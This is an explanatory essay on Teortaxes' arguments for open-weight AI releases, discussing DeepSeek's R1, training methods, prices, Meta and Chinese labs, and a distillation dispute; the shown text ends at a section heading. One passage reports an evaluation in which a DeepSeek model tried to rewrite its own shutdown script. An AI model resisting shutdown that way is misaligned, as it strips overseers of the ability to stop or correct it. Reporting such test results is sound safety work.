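# Teortaxes' case for open-weight AI models and against restricting their release

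## Who is Teortaxes, and what does it mean to release a model's weights?

Teortaxes is the pseudonym of a commentator on X who writes about AI and closely follows the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Teortaxes argues that developers should be free to release a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. In Teortaxes' view, these releases do much good, and the people who want to restrict them have not made their case. Teortaxes has argued this over a long period, mostly in short posts and replies, and often jokingly.

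Teortaxes is also a self-described DeepSeek fan, which is relevant when weighing Teortaxes' praise of the company, but has criticized its models too. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Teortaxes agreed with another user that OpenAI's o1 was clearly ahead of it, and complained that R1 kept mistaking its own earlier words for the user's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), an issue of his AI newsletter on Substack (thezvi), includes both remarks and quotes or cites Teortaxes nine times in all.

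Mowshowitz disagrees with Teortaxes about releasing weights. One heading in the same issue reads "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He looks to Teortaxes for analysis of DeepSeek's engineering, but doesn't always accept it. He agreed that the features R1 lacked would be easy to add, but doubted Teortaxes' claim that DeepSeek could match OpenAI's stronger o3 within a month if it had the computing power.

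### What comes in the download

A language model is a very large arithmetic procedure, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds. In training, the developer runs text through the procedure, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights to make it slightly less wrong, and repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights stop changing. They contain everything the model has learned, from French grammar to a tendency to refuse certain requests.

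The weights fit in a set of files. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights) and takes up 865 gigabytes on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. That is a little over four bits per number, and the files would fit on an ordinary external drive. DeepSeek released them under the MIT license, a short standard text that lets anyone use, copy, alter and share them.

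An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though its developer usually doesn't release the training data. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to a service that the developer or a partner operates.

Someone who holds the files can run the model on their own machines, so no other company sees what they type. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that local hosting guarantees access to the same version for as long as the user wants it, and allows unrestricted fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change its behaviour or add a skill. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters without sending them anywhere. The holder can also inspect the model while it works, recording its intermediate numbers and changing some of them to see how the answer changes, whereas a closed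 service returns only the answer.

Running or fine-tuning a large model can require expensive hardware, and the main point of Solaiman and colleagues is that a model can be available without being accessible. They put the price of the eight graphics processors recommended for DeepSeek's V3 at $256,000, not including the servers around them. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, though there are methods that need less memory, with some loss of performance. Large models can sometimes run on more modest hardware. Mowshowitz reproduces a report from the developer Awni Hannun, who compressed the full R1 to about four bits per weight and ran it on two high-end Apple desktop computers, where it produced text faster than a person reads.

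Many users of open-weight models don't run them on their own hardware but rent access from a company other than the developer. This can appeal to developers who lack the computers to meet demand themselves. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the full weights within days, which would let other organizations host the model on their own computers.

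### What a closed service keeps in the developer's hands

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers or a partner's, so the operator can log it, block it, or cut off the person who sent it. The developer can also replace or retire the model. Developers use this control partly for commercial ends and partly to try to prevent harmful use, through trained refusals, filters and monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the difference as one of ownership, since an open-weight model can belong to its user, while a company only lets the user have a closed one for now, under the company's rules. The essay grants that criminals using open-weight models are also free of the company's control.

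DeepSeek offers R1 both through its own chatbot and as weights that people can run themselves, so users can check where censorship happens. In January 2025, people using the chatbot saw it start to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and then delete the answer. Kevin Xu found no such censorship when he ran the open version locally, and concluded that it happened in the cloud service. David Finsterwalder disagreed because he got a great many refusals from the smaller R1 versions he tried. Mowshowitz thought the weights themselves had some slant, but that the heavier censorship was in a separate layer on top.

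That seems the likeliest reading, and it applies well beyond Chinese politics. A filter that runs on the company's servers isn't included in the download. Refusals trained into the weights are, but the new holder can try to train them out. People who object to censorship will count this as a benefit, but the same applies to a filter that blocks help with malware.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

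Once other people have copied the files, the developer cannot change or delete those copies. It can take down the download page, release a corrected version, or choose a stricter licence for the next model, but the old files will keep working on any machine that holds them, without any connection to the developer.

When someone finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the developer changes the model on its own servers, which switches every user to the new version at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version, and a user who wants the flaw will keep using the old one.

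Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that release is irreversible. Mowshowitz, who regards this as a reason for alarm, calls released weights "forever". *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, which had just published two open-weight models, says outright that release is irreversible and argues for proceeding in stages for that reason. Permanence also benefits users. A company that builds its business on a downloaded model knows that nobody can withdraw it, and nobody could give that assurance while keeping the power to recall the model.

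People fear two kinds of harm from an irreversible release. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do serious harm, for instance in cyberattacks or biological attacks. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems themselves act against human interests and cannot be stopped. Either risk may be large in total even if a particular release adds little to it, so much of the argument over restrictions concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. If a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a search engine and last year's downloadable model, the new release has a small marginal risk, however severe the attack.

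### Open weights are not quite open source

People commonly call models like DeepSeek's "open source", and DeepSeek did so itself in the summary of its R1 paper. Astral Codex Ten likens open weights to open-source software, where the author publishes the code. Users can get and modify both for free, but they learn less from weights than from source code, because weights are the product of training and reveal rather little about how the developer produced them.

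The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into training data, weights and code. For a model to count as open source, its developer must release the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how it was built. The aim is to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. On this view, an open-weight release provides those freedoms only in part, with studying and modifying the most limited.

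By that standard hardly any well-known model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. (The ten points Mozilla prints beside this finding are from the Initiative's software definition, which doesn't cover training data; the requirement comes from the AI definition.) Fully open models do exist outside that group. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, and the Open Source Initiative points to Olmo, from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new facts to Olmo's training data and tracked when the model memorized and forgot them, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

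DeepSeek is only partly open about how it trains its models. It explains its methods at unusual length, including the approaches that failed, but a commentator called 1a3orn noticed that the R1 paper gives almost no detail about the environments (the practice tasks and automatic checks) in which the model learned to reason. A release like this gives many people the finished model, while the developer keeps much of the knowledge of how to make it. Anyone who claims that open weights let others reproduce or audit a model has to account for that missing knowledge.

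### Base models, reasoning models and distillation

A base model has been trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions or reason at length. If asked "What is 17 times 24?", it may well produce another question, because sums in its training data often came in lists. A reasoning model has had further training to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, so the answer is 408. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, for example by collecting many worked solutions like this from a strong model and training a smaller one to produce the same kind of text.

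DeepSeek's releases of that winter included all three. V3 was the base model. DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct final answers and a fixed format, without grading the reasoning in between. Early versions produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek made some fixes, and the result was R1. It then used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The smaller of these six run on a personal computer.

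These distinctions affect what a release gives away. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who publishes a base model has more or less published the reasoning version too, because the second step is so cheap. V3's headline computing cost was about six million dollars, and he puts the step from V3 to R1 at perhaps two or three million more. That second figure is a guess he got from Anthropic's model Claude, so it can be trusted only as a rough estimate, but a rough estimate is enough for his argument. Distillation requires only the stronger model's outputs, so if a developer sells its model's answers, others can train on them even when the weights are private.

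### What Teortaxes' posts can support

No book or policy paper sets out Teortaxes' whole position. Teortaxes' views are spread across a large number of posts, many of them replies to other people, and a good share of these posts reach a wider audience because Mowshowitz picked them out.

An exchange from January 2025 shows the difficulty. Teortaxes had suggested that DeepSeek train its next models in pairs, with one copy playing a demanding user and the other solving the problems, and predicted that training on human ratings would end within the year. Zack Davis asked what taking humans out of the loop meant for safety. Teortaxes answered that both copies should be rewarded for being very nice, after which it would be "mostly smooth sailing", but added that this "might be harder than I put it." Mowshowitz laughed and agreed that it would be harder.

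Teortaxes probably thought the problem was manageable that month and didn't want to write an essay about it. It would be a stretch to cite the first half of the answer as a considered view that loss of control is easy to avoid, or the second half as a concession to the other side.

The forecasts are easier to judge. In the same weeks, Teortaxes expected "a very smart V3.5 soon" and said that DeepSeek's highest priority for V4 was unlimited context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). DeepSeek released no V3.5 before V4. Willison records that the last release before V4 was V3.2, in December 2025. But V4 can take in a million tokens (word fragments), about eight times what Teortaxes thought DeepSeek could in theory offer with R1. These forecasts were decent on direction but weak on timing, and Teortaxes' other remarks about what DeepSeek will do next should be treated in roughly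 the same way.

It is also a mistake to read enthusiasm for a model as an argument about policy. The nine passages in Mowshowitz's R1 issue are about how good R1 is and what DeepSeek lacks, not whether weights should be public. It is safe to say that Teortaxes favours release and opposes restricting it, because the theme recurs so often and in so many settings. A narrower claim, such as how dangerous a model would have to be before Teortaxes wanted it withheld, needs support from a post on that point, cited with its date and the remark it was a reply to.

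## What does Teortaxes think open releases achieve?

Supporters of open weights usually claim that releases speed up research, lower prices, and free users from dependence on a few companies. In January 2025 posts about R1, Teortaxes mostly discusses the effect on research, and praises the release without stating the argument for openness.

### What researchers got from R1

The R1 paper ends with what DeepSeek still had to improve, but Teortaxes thought the remaining engineering hardly mattered. Teortaxes saw "no ceiling to basic good-enough GRPO and a strong base model", and added, "This is it, the whole recipe. Enjoy." If so, DeepSeek had given anyone with a good base model and enough computing power a complete method for making a reasoning model and continuing to improve it.

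GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a kind of reinforcement learning: the model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program checks each answer *i* and gives it a reward, *r*. The program then works out how far each answer stands above or below the rest of its group, which is its advantage, *A*:

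$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

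So the method can only build on what the base model already sometimes gets right, which is presumably why Teortaxes specified a strong one. It also needs many problems that a program can check and that are neither impossible nor trivial for the model.

DeepSeek first applied this to V3's base model without showing it any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. Its reasoning grew longer during training, at what looked to Mowshowitz like a steady rate, and it began to reconsider its first approach to a problem. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment", but Mowshowitz thought anyone should expect it, since human writing is full of people doing the same. For R1, DeepSeek started the model off with a small set of examples and rewarded it for sticking to one language. It also trained the model on a selection of generated answers, especially for tasks like creative writing, and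 ran a further round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper has a section on what didn't work. DeepSeek had tried a process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning and not just the final answer. It had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branching lines of reasoning and concentrates on the promising ones. Sasha Rush said that he and others had speculated about four ways to build a model like o1, and that the answer was the simplest, "Guess and Check". A lab about to spend months on one of the harder methods could now reconsider. But it might give up too early if Lifan Yuan was right that the problems with process reward models were fixable.

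Along with the paper, DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the six distilled models, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek noted that reinforcement learning would improve the distilled models further, but had not applied it to them. Other researchers soon worked on related questions. The *'DeepSeek' directory*, a list of links on the essayist Gwern's website, includes a 2025 study by Dang and Ngo of what works when using reinforcement learning to train small models to reason, a set of checkable mathematics problems from He and colleagues, and a study by Lee and colleagues of how a reasoning model verifies its own answers.

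But the recipe was in the paper, so DeepSeek could have saved other labs nearly as much time by publishing the method and the failed attempts without releasing the weights. This seems to me the best objection to treating R1 as evidence that open weights in particular help research, and it is about half right.

The weights let outsiders build on the distilled models, look inside R1, and test it without DeepSeek's filters. Testing without filters can change the results. In late November 2026 the organization Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Anyone who could test only the filtered service would have seen the lower figure. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes both this evaluation and the policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December.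 In the policy, DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up academic research, help the economy, and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

"The whole recipe" was also an overstatement. The paper left out the training environments, and Teortaxes knew how much work those took. In another post from the same weeks, Teortaxes wrote that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, might urgently need "not just GPUs but 1000 more engineers" to produce "diverse verifiable scenario seeds and filters", the problems GRPO learns from. If that takes a thousand engineers, a lab with only the paper still has a lot to do.

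### Was computing power all that DeepSeek lacked?

Usually, though, Teortaxes named computing power as the bottleneck. Teortaxes said the next step was "putting together that 32,000-node cluster and going BRRRR", and the forecast about matching o3 also depended on computing power. Teortaxes didn't expect the Chinese government to help, because the Communist Party was "blind to this and will remain blind".

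Liang seems to have agreed about the shortage. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview from early 2025, the investor Kevin Xu discusses Liang's meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, shortly before the Chinese New Year. According to the leak Xu considered most reliable, Liang said that DeepSeek was short of chips and that American export controls really hurt. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought the chips existed in China and that DeepSeek could get them by partnering with a large cloud company. The meeting also suggests that "blind" is too strong, since Liang was probably the only developer of advanced AI models there.

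The o3 forecast is hard to score because it depended on computers DeepSeek didn't have. Teortaxes' plainer forecast, that "a very polished R2" would follow, went badly. The *‘DeepSeek’ directory* lists a June 2025 Reuters story, citing The Information, that R2's launch had stalled because Liang was unhappy with its progress. The DeepSeek releases it lists after that are V3.1, V3.2 and V4, with no R2. A chip shortage could explain the delay, but so could a recipe that needed more work than Teortaxes thought. DeepSeek's researchers later published a paper about mathematical reasoning that a model can verify for itself, which goes beyond rewarding correct final answers.

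### Competition and prices

Teortaxes mentions prices only once in Mowshowitz's issue, reporting that a hosting company, kluster.ai, was selling overnight use of R1 at a discount. Teortaxes draws no lesson from this, but it is a good example of how open weights can lower prices. Any company with the hardware can sell access to the same model, so hosts compete mainly on price and service.

When R1 launched, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1. R1 cost about $0.55 and $2.19, so o1 was about 27 times as expensive for both. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would have cost about 32 cents with o1 and just over one cent with R1.

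Mowshowitz thought R1's real price advantage over o1 was nearer tenfold for people who wanted only the final answer, because R1's users also pay for the tokens in its reasoning. A reader pointed out in the comments that OpenAI charges for o1's reasoning too, even though it hides that reasoning. The 27-fold figure is therefore still correct if the two models' reasoning is similar in length.

R1's cost advantage depends more on which model it is compared with. On PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, Kartik Valmeekam found that R1 performed about as well as o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, at a twenty-first of the cost. But R1 cost a little over half as much as o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a per-token price several times higher than R1's, but it cost a fifth as much as R1 on this test, apparently because it produced far less text. It also scored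 badly.

Openness may not be why R1 was cheap. Xu told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably charged about what it cost to run the model, and could afford to because a hedge fund financed it and nobody expected revenue. A closed R1 could have launched at the same price. Openness matters more when the developer later wants to raise prices. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in list prices for an open model. Users of an open model can respond to an increase like this by looking for another host, while customers of a closed one would have to pay more or change models.

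Mozilla also has the most useful recent comparison of open and closed models, dated 1 September 2026. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and cost 60% as much. The top four models were closed and the next four open. Open models have been about four months behind on average on another combined measure, from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla itself estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla warns that the gap resets with every release cycle, so these figures date quickly.

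The averages don't show how much the results vary by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in a public website-building contest and was half a point behind OpenAI's Sol in a test of working in a computer terminal. In professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means its answer would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

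R1 cost less than 4% as much as o1 and was clearly weaker. Twenty months later, the best open model was nearly as good as the best closed model and cost 60% as much. These are different models from different companies, so they don't establish a trend, but R1's 27-fold discount shouldn't be treated as the normal benefit of open weights.

Low prices also make it unclear who will pay for the next model. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* estimates that open models do a third of the work and earn 4% of the money. On those figures, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work. The difference saves users a lot of money but leaves a poor return for anyone who trains a model and gives it away.

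If developers stop releasing strong models, the pressure on prices could disappear too. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation, and expects a handful of closed companies to capture much of that difference if no open model competes with them. He allows that cheaper training might prevent this. DeepSeek has not stopped, but its December policy requires a separate approval to release the weights of a model it has already approved for its own online service. The possibility that releases will stop seems a more serious weakness in the competition argument than any doubt about R1's price, because the pressure on prices lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying for new releases.

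### Who can own a very large model?

None of the Teortaxes posts that Mowshowitz quotes in his R1 issue discusses users owning a model or power concentrated in a few firms, though these are common arguments for open weights. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

Unlike a yeoman, who owned his land, most people don't own the hardware to run a model the size of V4-Pro. Early users of R1 faced this problem immediately. One, who posts as Gallabytes, wanted to use it for work but worried about leaking confidential material to DeepSeek. David Holz suggested running it themselves, but Gallabytes thought that would be expensive and had been hoping for another host with a better privacy policy.

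Seth Rose tried to run a compressed version of the full R1 on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, and ran out of storage. Even at four bits per weight, R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 335 gigabytes. Awni Hannun recommended the distilled model with 32 billion parameters, which needs about 32 gigabytes at eight bits each. Rose could run that model on his own laptop, but it is much smaller than R1. Mozilla's figures give a rough idea of how much capability people gave up in 2026 to run a model on smaller hardware. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

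For most people, then, the largest open models offer a choice of host. That choice is still useful, because a user who disliked DeepSeek's rules could use R1 through Microsoft's Azure cloud or through Perplexity, an AI search company that ran it on American servers and promised not to censor it. But a choice between cloud companies does little about power concentrated in a few firms, and some of those firms strongly favor open weights. Astral Codex Ten mentions that several of Silicon Valley's biggest companies had just signed an open letter supporting them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate.

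Hardware is less of an obstacle for organizations. In Mozilla's developer survey, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the gap was no smaller at large companies, which can afford the machines. Mozilla attributes the gap to poor deployment tools. A hospital or bank with a server and competent staff can therefore have most of the independence described in the ownership argument, while someone with one graphics card has to either use a weaker model or run a stronger one on somebody else's computer.

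## How does Teortaxes judge Meta, the Chinese labs and the closed Western labs?

Anyone who wants to run a model on their own graphics card needs some company to keep publishing models small enough to fit on it. In 2023 and 2024, that company was often Meta. Teortaxes says much more about the Chinese labs that replaced Meta in this role.

### Meta's changing policy

Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, they gave Meta influence over the industry, while its rivals earned more by selling access. According to Fortune (2024), Llama had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy by the time Llama 3 came out, in April and July 2024. Mowshowitz was less impressed in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (thezvi), where he called the largest version probably the best open model of its size but put it behind OpenAI's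 GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

With the July release, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He expected AI to develop as Linux, the free operating system, had, and thought open models would be safer because many people could examine them. He also argued that China would steal closed models anyway, so America would gain little by keeping them secret. Lennart Heim supported the release but disagreed with this argument. He pointed out that a thief keeps a stolen model secret, while a public release gives it to everyone. He added that weights are easier to guard than ideas because the files are large.

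Zuckerberg had business reasons too. He didn't want Meta to depend on another company's model, and he had a long list of complaints about Apple's control over what Meta could offer on iPhones. Meta also didn't sell access to its models. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" in the way "it does for closed providers". Mowshowitz concluded that Meta would keep releasing stronger models until somebody stopped it, though he allowed that Meta might not act on what the letter said.

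Meta faltered without anyone having to stop it. In April 2025, three months after R1 had reportedly put the company into "panic mode", in VentureBeat's words, it released two disappointing Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Composio's *Notes on Llama 4* (2025) reports a score of 16% on Aider Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several languages, about the same as a Qwen coding model a tenth of the size. Maverick did very well on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, but Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. Meta also released no small model this time. Even Scout has 109 billion parameters, which take up about 55 gigabytes at four bits each.

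Llama's license was another problem. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and Composio complained that Europeans couldn't use the models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, by contrast, were available under the MIT license. Willison (2025) thought Llama's "janky license" could now be enough to make people choose DeepSeek, Qwen or another competitor.

Composio includes an initial reaction from Teortaxes under the heading "The Misses", so the reaction was presumably unfavourable. Mowshowitz's Llama 3.1 issue doesn't quote Teortaxes, and a search found no statement by Teortaxes on Llama's licence or Meta's motives.

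After Llama 4, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, and put money into a new lab whose main models were closed. Meta maintains that it never abandoned openness and only needed to catch up fast. Siegler, in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, sees some truth in that but doubts that Meta would be talking about openness if it were in the lead. In 2025 Meta had said it would train "a mix of open and closed models". It had never released everything it made, but Siegler called it "bullshit" to present this approach as nothing new. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*, a blog post from April 2026, gives two possible explanations for the change. Either Meta had used Llama to weaken OpenAI's position and now wanted an advantage of its own, or the reception of Llama 4 had discouraged it from publishing unfinished work.

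In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. Meta trained it by distillation from its larger closed model, Muse Spark, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 too. Willison (2026) welcomed the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard permissive one, in place of the old Llama terms. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America should answer Chinese open models with better ones of its own.

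Neither Muse model was at the frontier, and Siegler guesses that Meta will keep its next one, codenamed Watermelon, closed if it matches the best models. If that guess is right, Meta now does roughly what OpenAI and Google do, giving away models weaker than the ones it competes with. Meta's competitive position explains its policy since 2023 better than the principles in Zuckerberg's letter do.

### Qwen's share of the credit

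In March 2026, while Meta's new models were still closed, several people left the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models. Teortaxes responded that Qwen had "largely kept open source alive". This is quite a concession from a DeepSeek fan, because it gives DeepSeek the smaller share of the credit. But it was a farewell tribute, and people tend to be generous in those.

There is still good evidence for it. DeepSeek built some of R1's distilled versions on Qwen, and Mowshowitz noticed that these clearly beat the Llama-based ones on benchmarks. Qwen was already popular before R1. In December 2024 the commentator TP Huang listed it as the second most downloaded language model on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reproduced the list in *DeepSeek v3*, though he suspected Huang of bias towards China.

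How accurate "largely" is depends on what people needed. Someone with one graphics card could run a small Qwen model, but V3 and R1 were far too big. Someone who wanted the most capable open model at the end of 2024 would have chosen V3, which Mowshowitz thought was clearly the best. Willison also lists Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral's models as serious competitors to Llama. Without Qwen, people would still have had open models in 2025, but a poorer choice of small ones.

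### A fan's complaints about DeepSeek

Teortaxes praises DeepSeek but has also criticized it fairly harshly. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 ranked 22nd on AidanBench, which measures how many different answers a model can give before it repeats itself or stops making sense. Teortaxes faulted the test for combining several abilities into one score and so penalizing a repetitive model however well it followed instructions. But Teortaxes also called the repetitiveness "a huge defect" and saw it as a sign of the remaining gap between DeepSeek and the "Western frontier" in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a usable assistant.

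Teortaxes added that if AidanBench's creator published separate scores for coherence and novelty, and V3 did badly on both, then "my hypothesis is bogus, probably". Mowshowitz wasn't persuaded that the test was at fault. He thought V3 was better than its rank suggested but really was poor at what AidanBench measures. When another user complained that V3 got stuck repeating itself, Teortaxes agreed that such "doom loops" were its worst failure, and gave them as one reason for rarely using DeepSeek's own website.

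### The distillation dispute

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that this method, called distillation, is common and legitimate, and says that labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It complained that these three had broken its terms of service and evaded its restrictions on where people can use Claude.

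Teortaxes replied that DeepSeek's share was about "3 alpaca datasets". The Alpaca dataset contains 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write in 2023. They then used the examples to teach a small Llama model to follow instructions, which is also distillation. The table converts Anthropic's counts for each lab into the same unit, using the figures in *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. All the counts are minimums.

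| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the three labs' total | Alpaca datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.9% | 3 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 20.5% | 65 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 78.5% | 250 |

Teortaxes' arithmetic is right, since three Alpaca datasets contain 156,000 examples, but the comparison is a less reliable measure of what DeepSeek gained. Most Alpaca answers are short, while DeepSeek was after Claude's reasoning, and one worked solution to a hard problem can run to several pages. The 150,000 exchanges could easily contain many times as much text as three Alpaca datasets. Three Alpaca datasets are also not a negligible amount, since one was enough to make a noticeable difference to a small model.

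Teortaxes did not defend Moonshot or MiniMax, and the same comparison makes their use of Claude look very large. The comparison also doesn't refute the complaint about fraudulent accounts, which would be just as valid even if there had been few exchanges.

The size of DeepSeek's share matters more to Just Security's argument that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". If DeepSeek's low costs depended on copying, its engineering deserves much less praise than Teortaxes gives it. With a count of only 150,000, Claude probably wasn't the main source, but DeepSeek could have copied other models too. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

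There had been earlier hints of this. When Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times which model it was, it answered GPT-4 five times. Mowshowitz thought this was weak evidence of copying, because V3 could have learned this answer from the internet, which is full of text in which an AI says it is GPT-4. He took it as a sign that DeepSeek hadn't filtered its training data very well.

Copying is a poor explanation for R1's reasoning in particular. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek couldn't simply collect it, and R1-Zero had learned to reason from rewards without worked examples. DeepSeek may well have saved some money by using American models' answers, but neither Anthropic's count nor OpenAI's complaint shows how much.

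### Was open release a Chinese state strategy?

In January 2025, Teortaxes said that the Chinese Communist Party was "blind to this" and that one could model it "as part of a Washingtonian 4D chess game". The joke seems to be that Beijing was neglecting DeepSeek so badly that it might as well have been working for the Americans. Mowshowitz also described the party as "asleep at the wheel", and didn't think R1's release was part of its strategy.

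The other view is that free Chinese models serve the Chinese state by taking users and influence from American companies. This view has some merit. Siegler explains that with open weights, an American company that distrusts China too much to send its data to a Chinese service can still run a Chinese model on an American cloud. If the models are nearly as good and much cheaper, many companies will be tempted to use them.

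But China could benefit from these releases without having planned them, and the case of R1 suggests that it didn't plan them. The heaviest censorship was in DeepSeek's chatbot, and people who downloaded the weights avoided most of it. Helen Toner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, explained at the time that China's rules were much stricter for products offered to the public than for models people run themselves. If the government had wanted to spread its version of Tiananmen Square through R1, it would hardly have kept looser rules for the downloadable model. It might still have had economic aims, which wouldn't require any censorship.

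Teortaxes' prediction that the party "will remain blind" was less accurate. By July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models, and it is hard to believe Beijing was still unaware of these models. Even so, Siegler notes that the Chinese labs had begun to change their terms and the models they release. That may mean they need revenue, and it does not fit well with the idea of a state campaign to give models away.

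### Why closed labs keep their weights

Teortaxes has acknowledged that closed models were better, as in the remarks about o1 and the "Western frontier". When people on an erotic role-play forum started using V3, Teortaxes explained that Anthropic's Claude Opus was "scarce these days, and V3 is basically free". A search found no post in which Teortaxes assesses OpenAI's or Anthropic's reasons for keeping their weights closed.

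Fortune describes two kinds of reasons for keeping models closed. Open release could help people spread misinformation or carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks. A lab could also lose its competitive edge, because rivals could copy the model, fine-tune it or sell it more cheaply. In his remark about revenue in 2024, Zuckerberg conceded that this second reason applies to the closed labs.

Anthropic emphasizes safety. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Quartz (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Gupta writes in *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter* that Amodei objects to releasing dangerous models mainly because nobody can take them back. Amodei was responding partly to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban "as a means of protecting our business", in his words as quoted by TweakTown. Siegler also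 reports that suspicion, but adds that others think Amodei and his colleagues probably mean what they say.

OpenAI and Google release open models that are much weaker than their best, and do so months later. Concern about either safety or revenue could explain this, because an older, weaker model is less dangerous and also earns less.

A better test of a lab's motives is a closed model weaker than weights anyone can already download. Keeping it closed does little for safety, because an attacker could use the stronger open model instead. In Mozilla's September 2026 ranking, every closed model below the top four was weaker than an open one, at least on general benchmarks. A lab would withhold such models mostly for commercial reasons, even if its fears about its best model are sincere.

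## Are the arguments for restricting open weights overstated?

Mowshowitz has no model to sell, so commercial motives can't explain his case against open weights. He made it in January 2025 in the R1 issue of his newsletter, thezvi, after much praise for R1 itself. He expected people to muddle through whatever harm R1 caused, but he worried that developers would release much stronger models in the same way.

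### The case for restriction

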